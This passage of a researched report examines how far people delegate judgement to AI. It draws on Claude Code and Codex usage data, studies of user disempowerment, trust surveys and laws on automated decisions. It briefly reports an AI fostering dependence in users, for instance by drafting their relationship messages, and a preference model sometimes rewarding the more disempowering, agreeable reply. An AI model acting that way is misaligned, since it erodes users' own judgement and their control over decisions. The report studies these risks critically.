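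Comparing products directly avoids part of this problem. In the June edition, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher on Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another of its products. About a third of the gap arose because people produced different things with Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

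Claude Code users choose more powerful models more often, but this does not fully explain the gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. The product may encourage people to delegate, or people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code. A single prompt can also contain a detailed brief that would have taken several rounds in chat.

The results from OpenAI's records depend heavily on the unit of measurement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The last column of the table counts tokens, the small units of text a model produces, as of June 2026.

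| Type of user | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Only a minority of users outside OpenAI used the agent, but it already accounted for most of the tokens used in organisations. Neither count measures decisions. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to carry out one human decision, while someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a marriage may hand over a far more important judgement in a few hundred tokens.

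Johnston and colleagues describe most Codex use as delegated production, in which people ask the agent to do work rather than give advice. They contrast this with earlier research on ChatGPT, which found that nearly half of all prompts asked for information or advice. People are also delegating larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made at least one request that would take a person an estimated hour or more.

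At some point people can no longer read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees have turned to building tools that monitor the agents, so their ability to disagree with the agents depends partly on what those tools show them.

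### How long agents run and how often people stop them

Claude Code automatically records when it starts and stops and whether the user approves its actions, so measures based on these events do not depend on a model to interpret the conversation. Anthropic used them to study agent autonomy in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and then fell somewhat.

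Longer turns are weak evidence that people are giving up control. They may reflect greater trust or harder tasks, and a faster model would shorten them without changing who decides.

When these records were collected, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

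This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate does not show that experienced users catch as many problems. New users can refuse an action when Claude asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt it. Many interruptions also don't express disagreement. In about 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

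Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps if the agent recognises when it is unsure. It also gives the agent considerable influence over which questions the user decides, since a user who relies on being asked may never learn about the choices the agent made without asking.

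Anthropic's API data also suggest that people supervise complex work less closely. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Customers may review the work later in ways these records do not capture.

The approval measure became much less informative in August 2026, when automatic review became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. A separate model now checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. New users therefore start by giving Claude a degree of autonomy that earlier users tended to grant only with experience. The share of sessions without manual approval would jump that August even if nobody trusted Claude more. The company's new default moved the routine right to approve actions from users to software, although users could take it back in the settings.

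### Conversations that may weaken a person's own judgement

We can learn little from coding sessions about people who ask an AI how to handle their relationships. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs of harm to users' judgement. Their study is about individuals, whereas the theory of gradual disempowerment is about whole institutions. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

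Logs seldom show what users went on to believe or do, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. It distinguishes three forms, which Sharma and colleagues illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
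- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, and may come to rank economic needs above nature against their own values.
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves a value-laden decision or action to the AI, such as writing a public comment that turns out not to reflect the user's position.

Deference alone does not count as disempowerment, and losing a skill does not always count either. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars can use satellite navigation to know where she is and go where she wants.

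Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe forms, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even a rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean 50,000 such conversations a day for an assistant that had 100 million.

In some of the most troubling cases, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next message. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

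Sharma and colleagues also describe "authority projection", in which users treat the AI as an authority over them. Some called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. The researchers classify this as an amplifying factor, meaning it makes disempowerment more likely but is not itself disempowerment.

Authority projection is a poor measure of everyday deference. Some of these exchanges, such as those where a user calls the AI "Master", may be role play in which the user remains in control. Someone who follows every recommendation without comment, such as a radiologist who signs whatever the software suggests, would show no sign of authority projection.

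Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They measured this trend only in conversations where users had chosen to submit feedback, and they do not claim to know why it occurred. Different people may have started giving feedback, users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters, or newer models may have behaved differently.

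Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Companies use people's preferences to train their models. In one test, a model trained to predict which replies people would prefer sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though it was meant to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A high rating may mean that the user enjoyed being agreed with, wanted someone else to decide, or received good advice. Users usually give the rating before they have seen how the advice turns out.

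### How far to trust the labels

Counts of rare events are especially sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose 500 in a million conversations are severe cases. If the model finds all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others, it will report about 1,000 cases, twice the true number.

Random errors distort the figures on planning and execution less. If the model credited 10% of decisions to the wrong party, a true user share of 75% for planning would appear as 70%, and a true share of 12.5% for execution would appear as 20%. The real division of labour would then be sharper than the reported one. It would be more serious if the model consistently credited users with every plan they accepted, because this would exaggerate their share of planning however many sessions the study included.

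Anthropic tested some of its labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. No automatic record shows who made a decision, so the label for who decided is much harder to check. The labels matched those of a strong reference model in most sessions, but two models can share a bias. People might not be a reliable standard either, because many sessions are too long and complex for them to label confidently.

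The results also depend on the sample. These people chose to use Claude, and about 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 involved computing or mathematical tasks, a much larger share than in most people's work. The decision study excluded sessions that Claude Code ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. People set up those sessions but make no decisions while they run, so including them would probably lower users' share of decisions.

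Companies that study their own products have an interest in the results. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that they remain in charge of Claude Code, and everyone who wrote OpenAI's Codex study was an employee or paid contractor of the company. The study of disempowerment shows that Anthropic publishes some unflattering findings, but outsiders cannot tell which questions a company has decided not to ask.

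The three outside teams that used Anthropic's tool could choose their own questions. Under their agreements, Anthropic could review their findings only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that could help with misuse. A team at Stanford University found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, close to the 70% figure for planning decisions. It also found that over half of conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Both findings can be true because people can direct work they delegate, as a client does when a lawyer drafts a contract.

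The Stanford team's independence makes its result more credible, but Claude labelled those conversations too. If Claude tends to describe users as in charge, both studies will contain the same error. Researchers could test for this by repeating the Greenfields experiment with consenting users and checking whether the decisions credited to users in the log follow the agent's assigned lean.

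## Surveys of trust and reliance

Pollsters can ask people whether they believe an AI system's answers and whether they think the system should have a say at all, which usage logs seldom show. Pollsters can also include people who never use AI. The answers vary a good deal with the wording of the question and with the human source that people compare AI to.

### Chatbots compared with doctors, officials and journalists

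*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 5,111 US adults. Respondents said how often they got health information from each of seven sources, then rated the accuracy of every source they used, even rarely. The table shows four of the seven sources. "Highly accurate" combines the answers "extremely" and "very" accurate.

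| Source of health information | Adults who use it at least sometimes | Users who call it highly accurate | Users who call it not too or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 85% | 65% | 4% |
| Major health websites | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| AI chatbots | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% | 47% |

Most adults who got health information from chatbots rated it "somewhat accurate", the middle answer. The 59% of adults who never used chatbots this way gave no rating. About 7% of all adults used chatbots for health information and considered them highly accurate, compared with about 62% for health care providers.

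Among people who often used chatbots for health information, 45% called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Good experiences may have raised the frequent users' trust, or these users may have used chatbots often because they already trusted them. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Comparing chatbots with doctors sets a high standard. Among people who got health information from government health agencies, 29% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans called it highly accurate. For news organisations and journalists, the figures were 19% and 6%. On this measure, chatbots ranked far below doctors and somewhat below government health agencies, but probably above news organisations and journalists.

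The *Digital News Report 2026*, the Reuters Institute's online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found more trust in the news than in AI chatbots. It found that 37% of people trusted the news, which the University of Oxford describes as the lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015. According to Press Gazette, only a fifth trusted answers from AI chatbots, and in the UK only 6% did. These results do not conflict with those of Pasquini and colleagues, who asked users of each source about the accuracy of health information, while the Reuters Institute asked about trust in the news generally.

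In a given week, 10% of people used a chatbot for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Therefore, at least half of those who trusted chatbots' answers did not use them for news weekly, and may have been judging by reputation or by experience with other subjects.

The Decoder reports that 33% of people who use chatbots for news use them to check whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks especially high where press freedom is low, as in Turkey, or where few people trust the news, as in Hungary. Asking a chatbot which newspaper to believe goes beyond handing over work, such as summarising an article, because it gives the chatbot influence over whose judgement the reader accepts.

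### Using AI without trusting it

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that 66% of respondents used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

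That combination is reasonable if people check the results. But 66% also said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they made mistakes in their work because of AI. The New Times does not specify whether these figures cover everyone or only people who use AI at work. The figures also give little indication of how often people skip the check, since someone who once failed to confirm a shop's opening hours might give the same answer as someone who never checks a contract.

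Respondents can report relying on AI without checking it only if they noticed doing so. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, their summary of their own survey, that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI or knew when or how people were using it. Experts can also miss their own reliance, as the Greenfields analysts did when they justified their choices without mentioning the agent. The share of people who rely on AI without checking could therefore be higher than the survey suggests.

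People can also worry more about AI as they use it more. Futurism reports that in surveys by the academic publisher Wiley, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about made-up information rose from 51% to 64%. Worry may have grown because researchers who used AI more saw more of its mistakes.

Even survey figures on use can differ widely, depending on the question and how answers are counted. In the October 2025 survey, 22% of US adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, or 40% counting those who did so rarely. Eight months later, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Because the questions were different, comparing the 34% with either earlier figure can't reliably show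 whether use rose or fell.

Kikuchi and colleagues came closer to asking about action, finding that 15% of adults used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. They did not ask what those people decided, but a chatbot's mistake is probably most dangerous when it leads someone not to see a doctor, because then no doctor can correct it.

### Why heavy delegators are optimistic

People who use AI for skilled work can report on it from experience, though they are not typical of the public. In April 2026 Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey of Claude users. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 sampled sessions each, so the survey's measure of delegation does not depend on their memory. The measure counts sessions in which people handed over whole tasks, even if they kept the important decisions.

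People who delegated more were more optimistic about how AI would affect their own work over the next year. They were more likely to expect improvements in their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, as well as in the meaning of their work, their contact with other people and their autonomy. This suggests that the people who delegate the most generally do not feel that AI is taking control of their work away from them.

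One explanation is that people who are enthusiastic about AI both delegate more and expect more from it. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough sign of enthusiasm. Delegation may also bring real benefits, or people with secure jobs may feel freer to experiment.

Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

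About 68% of respondents to Anthropic's survey said they learned more with AI, with similar shares among heavy and light delegators. This is weak evidence that delegation does not harm skills, because people may not notice a loss until they have to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers learned less when they had an AI assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that its results do not rule out skill loss.

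People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers concerned judgement and understanding context. Experienced workers may know more about what their jobs require, but they also have more reason to believe that their experience is hard to replace.

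About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 12% were women. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. The survey was therefore unlikely to include people who had tried Claude and stopped trusting it, or who had lost the work they used it for.

### Social scientists on their papers and their field

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. While 81% had used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 6% among public health researchers. Anthropic had recruited respondents for a study that offered access to a paid Claude plan, so use in these fields as a whole was probably lower.

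Researchers mostly used AI for analysis. Among those with coding agents, 97% had AI write code, but only a third of all AI users had it draft prose. Some may regard writing as the part of a paper that expresses their own judgement. Code also involves judgement calls, as in the Greenfields trial, and the survey did not establish whether the researchers or their agents made them.

Respondents were confident that AI would help people write publishable papers, and half rated its effect on productivity at 8 or higher on a 10-point scale. They were less confident about social science, and 70% rated AI's effect on the field lower than its effect on productivity. Those respondents could still expect the field to improve, since someone who answered 9 for productivity and 7 for the field would be optimistic about both. Still, the gap fits Kitcher's argument that what is best for each researcher may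 not be best for the community.

### What scientists want to keep under human control

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 scientists. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administration. Ai2 groups their conditions for trusting an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

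Several of these conditions have little to do with accuracy. An agent might analyse medical records correctly, but if it opened files that the researcher had no permission to share, the researcher could not properly use the result. Participants also wanted it to be clear who must verify AI-assisted findings and take responsibility for them.

Scientists in Ai2's study disagreed about which work should stay with people. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness when AI reviewed someone else's unpublished work. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use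 while learning skills to pass on to future students. This biologist did the work partly to learn how to judge it.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists on an OpenAI plan for academics. They often asked AI to propose what to investigate when exploring research directions, but typically supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

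Liao and colleagues also found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests, for example to ask for a check or a revision. Several of Ai2's participants said they checked answers against the original publications, which would not appear in a chat log. Scientists could therefore be checking carefully despite the low follow-up rate, but interviews alone don't show how often they do. Ai2's study had 17 participants from an existing network, so it is better evidence of scientists' reasons than of how many hold each view.

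### Checking the claim of an "expertise recession"

In August 2026, Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI, announced an "expertise recession", meaning a decline in automatic deference to professionals. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession" as people increasingly question professional credentials* (2026) reports that 53% of the company's 15,428 respondents used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agreed, and that 46% said credentials carried less weight than they once did.

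TechSpot does not report how Use.AI found its respondents, and a large sample can still be biased. If half of all adults use chatbots and the company reached only those users, its 53% would amount to about 27% of adults. Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed only 3,488 people, but they drew them from a panel of randomly selected adults and weighted the answers to match the population. One weakness of their method is that the response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. They publish that figure, so readers can take it into account.

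Checking an explanation is different from rejecting it. A patient may ask a chatbot about a diagnosis to understand it, then follow the doctor's advice with more confidence. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reports that 64% of respondents felt more confident challenging professional advice. This figure describes their confidence in themselves, and they may still think their doctors are usually right.

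Deference to professionals may be declining, but the Use.AI poll is weak evidence for it. The poll asked people to compare the present with the past, which is a poor way to measure a decline. Use.AI would need to ask similar samples the same question in several different years.

### Whether people accept the machine's role

A patient who acts on a diagnosis made with AI may approve of the AI's role, object to it or not know about it. The hospital's records would look the same in all three cases. Surveys can distinguish these cases by asking whether people consider an authority legitimate, meaning that it has a rightful claim to its role.

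Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 46% of US adults were not sure whether a health care provider had ever used AI in their care. Only 21% were comfortable with how much say they had over its use, while 63% wanted more. In the same survey, 81% said providers should tell them if AI is used to make a diagnosis, and 56% said so for scheduling an appointment. Many people evidently see using AI to assess their health as different from using it to organise their care, though wanting to be told about a use does not mean refusing it.

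Acceptance of AI can fall while its use grows. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) cites a national poll by Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% of people were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Pew Research Center found that 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot as of August 2024, and 51% said in June 2026 that they used one. People may be happy to consult a chatbot whose answer they can ignore, but still object when a hospital uses AI on their behalf.

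The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in another survey, of 5,119 US adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. A rule may therefore give a regulator or a hospital the final say without convincing the people affected that the right institution is deciding.

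## Legal rules on whose judgement counts

A law can settle who has the final say whether or not the people affected approve, so laws and court rulings are the most direct evidence of standing. They are weaker evidence of real authority, because the person legally in charge of a decision may still approve whatever a machine recommends. Some legislators and judges have tried to address this with rules about how much the person must contribute.

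### Europe's limit on decisions by machine alone

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This can cover a loan refusal but would not cover a film recommendation.

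GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still put their own case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

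The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could let software refuse loans and pay a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it with guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A radiologist who is authorized to reject the software's findings and competent to do so would meet both conditions even if she never rejected one.

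In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. Under one proposed change, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. This matters because showing that a person could have made the decision is one of the best ways to argue that automation was unnecessary.

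Under a draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, companies would still need a contract, a law or consent to justify an automated decision. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that this should happen in February. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the original Article 22 remains the law.

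### What the UK means by meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* includes them among the most significant departures from EU data protection law since Brexit.

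The Act treats a decision as fully automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A loan officer who reads an applicant's bank statements and then looks at a credit score is therefore more likely to count as meaningfully involved than one who sees only the score.

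The Act does not define "meaningful". Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A future government could require reviewers to see the underlying evidence, or decide that a brief look at the machine's recommendation is enough. Whether a clerk's review counts could therefore change even if the clerk works in the same way.

The larger change is that the UK now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health data. The EU forbids such automated decisions unless an exception applies. In the UK, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that organisations with these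 safeguards can automate decisions in many more circumstances.

This makes human judgement depend more on the person affected. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 of a lender's applicants and only 10 of them ask for a review. Even if the reviewers correct all 10 mistakes, the other 90 refusals stand. An applicant who doesn't know why the software refused the loan has little to base an objection on. The applicant first appeals to the organisation that made the decision. The Act requires "human intervention" at that stage but doesn't say that the reviewer must be independent of whoever set up the software.

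Police forces follow a similar rule but can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision without being asked, as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement.

The Act uses a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human being has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could have rejected every recommendation but never read one, the decisions would not count as entirely automated. Under the test for ordinary organisations, the same officer's involvement would probably not be meaningful. The intelligence services test concerns a person's standing, meaning what they are allowed to do, while the test for ordinary organisations comes closer to real authority.

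### Oversight and automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

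Laws rarely mention a psychological weakness, such as automation bias, in the people they rely on. But being aware of the bias may not do much to prevent it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output. An overseer may also know about automation bias in general without suspecting it in the case at hand.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from a face or another physical feature. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. The second confirmation helps only if the two people's errors are partly independent. If each would miss 20% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. If they tended to be fooled by the same resemblance, the figure could be close to 20%.

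None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the amended *Article 113* sets the date at 2 August 2028.

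### When a credit score is the decision

A company can also keep a person involved in a decision by having one organisation do the calculation and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

In *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender had refused credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score. The consumer then asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the deletion of data. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

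According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA responded that any harm to the consumer came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. On this view, SCHUFA only supplied the score, and the bank had both the right to decide and the responsibility for deciding.

The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). First, it reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the calculation was automated and a form of profiling. Third, the score significantly affected the consumer, because a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The court concluded that a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

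The court was also concerned about a gap in the law that could leave consumers without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer would have to ask the bank to explain it. But the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

The CJEU tested for real authority by looking at what usually happened after a low score, rather than at whether a loan officer had signed the decision. An officer who rejects every applicant with a low score is rubber-stamping, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

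Even so, a high rate of refusals is imperfect evidence that the score controls the decision. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them anyway after looking at their income and debts, the score changed the outcome for about 5. If they would have refused only 40, it changed the outcome for 55. The bank's records would show 95 refusals in both cases. Anthropic's Greenfields trial avoided this problem by choosing the agent's position at random. A bank could hardly assign credit scores at random, but it could ask some of its officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score.

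The ruling also makes a score's legal status depend on how the lender uses it. The same score may be an automated decision when one bank relies on it and background information when another gives it little weight. SCHUFA therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores to know its own duties.

The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to consider whether German law provided a valid exception. It did not ban credit scoring. The ruling remains the leading interpretation of Article 22 in the EU. UK courts may take it into account but are not bound by it, because it came after Brexit.

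### A risk score as one factor in a sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more permissive approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The software rated Loomis high risk. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

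Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how the software had weighed his answers. The score was also based on how groups of similar offenders had behaved, but he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

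Like the CJEU in SCHUFA, the Wisconsin court distinguished a score that contributes to a decision from one that determines it, but the two courts relied on different evidence. The CJEU considered what usually happened to people with low scores, while the Wisconsin court accepted, largely on the judge's own account, that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score.

That account may well have been accurate, because the judge had other reasons, including Loomis's criminal record. But people often misjudge what influenced them, as the Greenfields analysts and the estate agents shown false prices did. A judge who has seen a high-risk score can sincerely find independent reasons for a sentence that seemed appropriate because of the score.

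The warnings have a similar weakness to the AI Act's reference to automation bias. They tell judges to be careful but not how much less weight to give a particular score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts can give a machine's output authority without appointing the machine to decide anything. In England and Wales, they presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history, the wrongful conviction of people who ran local post offices.

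From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software for recording transactions, unrelated to modern AI. When it showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions.

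Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended abolishing this requirement. It considered the requirement impractical for complex systems and thought that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by wrong data. After Parliament repealed it, the courts relied on the presumption that machines work.

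Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge the figures now had to produce some evidence that Horizon was faulty, and that evidence was in records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held. From inside a branch, a subpostmaster could see only an unexplained shortfall, which theft could also have caused.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly can mislead a court even if computers are nearly always right, because the cases that reach court are not typical. Suppose 10,000 branches check their accounts in a given month. The software reports a false shortfall at 10 branches and a real one at five others, where someone has stolen money. It is right about 99.9% of branches, yet 10 of the 15 branches with a reported shortfall have an innocent subpostmaster. The software's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether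 a shortfall it reports is real.

Civil courts could put the burden on subpostmasters in another way. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007 the High Court held that Castleton, who had signed the branch's accounts, had to show that they were wrong. He could not, and the court ordered him to repay the money and pay about £321,000 in legal costs.

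In 2019, after more than 500 claimants sued together, the High Court examined Horizon itself and found that its bugs could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and had not disclosed what it knew about Horizon's problems. In 2024 Parliament took the rare step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by passing an Act.

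The presumption was therefore only part of the cause. Even under a stricter rule, a prosecutor could mislead a court by withholding evidence of faults. But a duty to show that the system was reliable would have forced the Post Office to address its reliability in every contested case, instead of waiting for a defendant to work out which document to request.

In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, but Parliament had not replaced it by the start of 2026. Almost all evidence now passes through a computer, and requiring an expert to certify every text message and speed camera would be slow and expensive. The Law Commission recognised this practical problem in the 1990s. One alternative is to require the party relying on a system to disclose the system's known faults and audit records whenever its output is central to the case, which would put the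 burden on the party that can most easily find out about faults.

### Robodebt and the cost of proving a machine wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from people based on a simple calculation. It compared the incomes that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with the annual incomes in their tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain why, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. The scheme did not use modern AI.

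The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student has no work for the first half of the year and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, then gets a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
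| Benefit received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$100 | Not claimed |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. After averaging, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,200.

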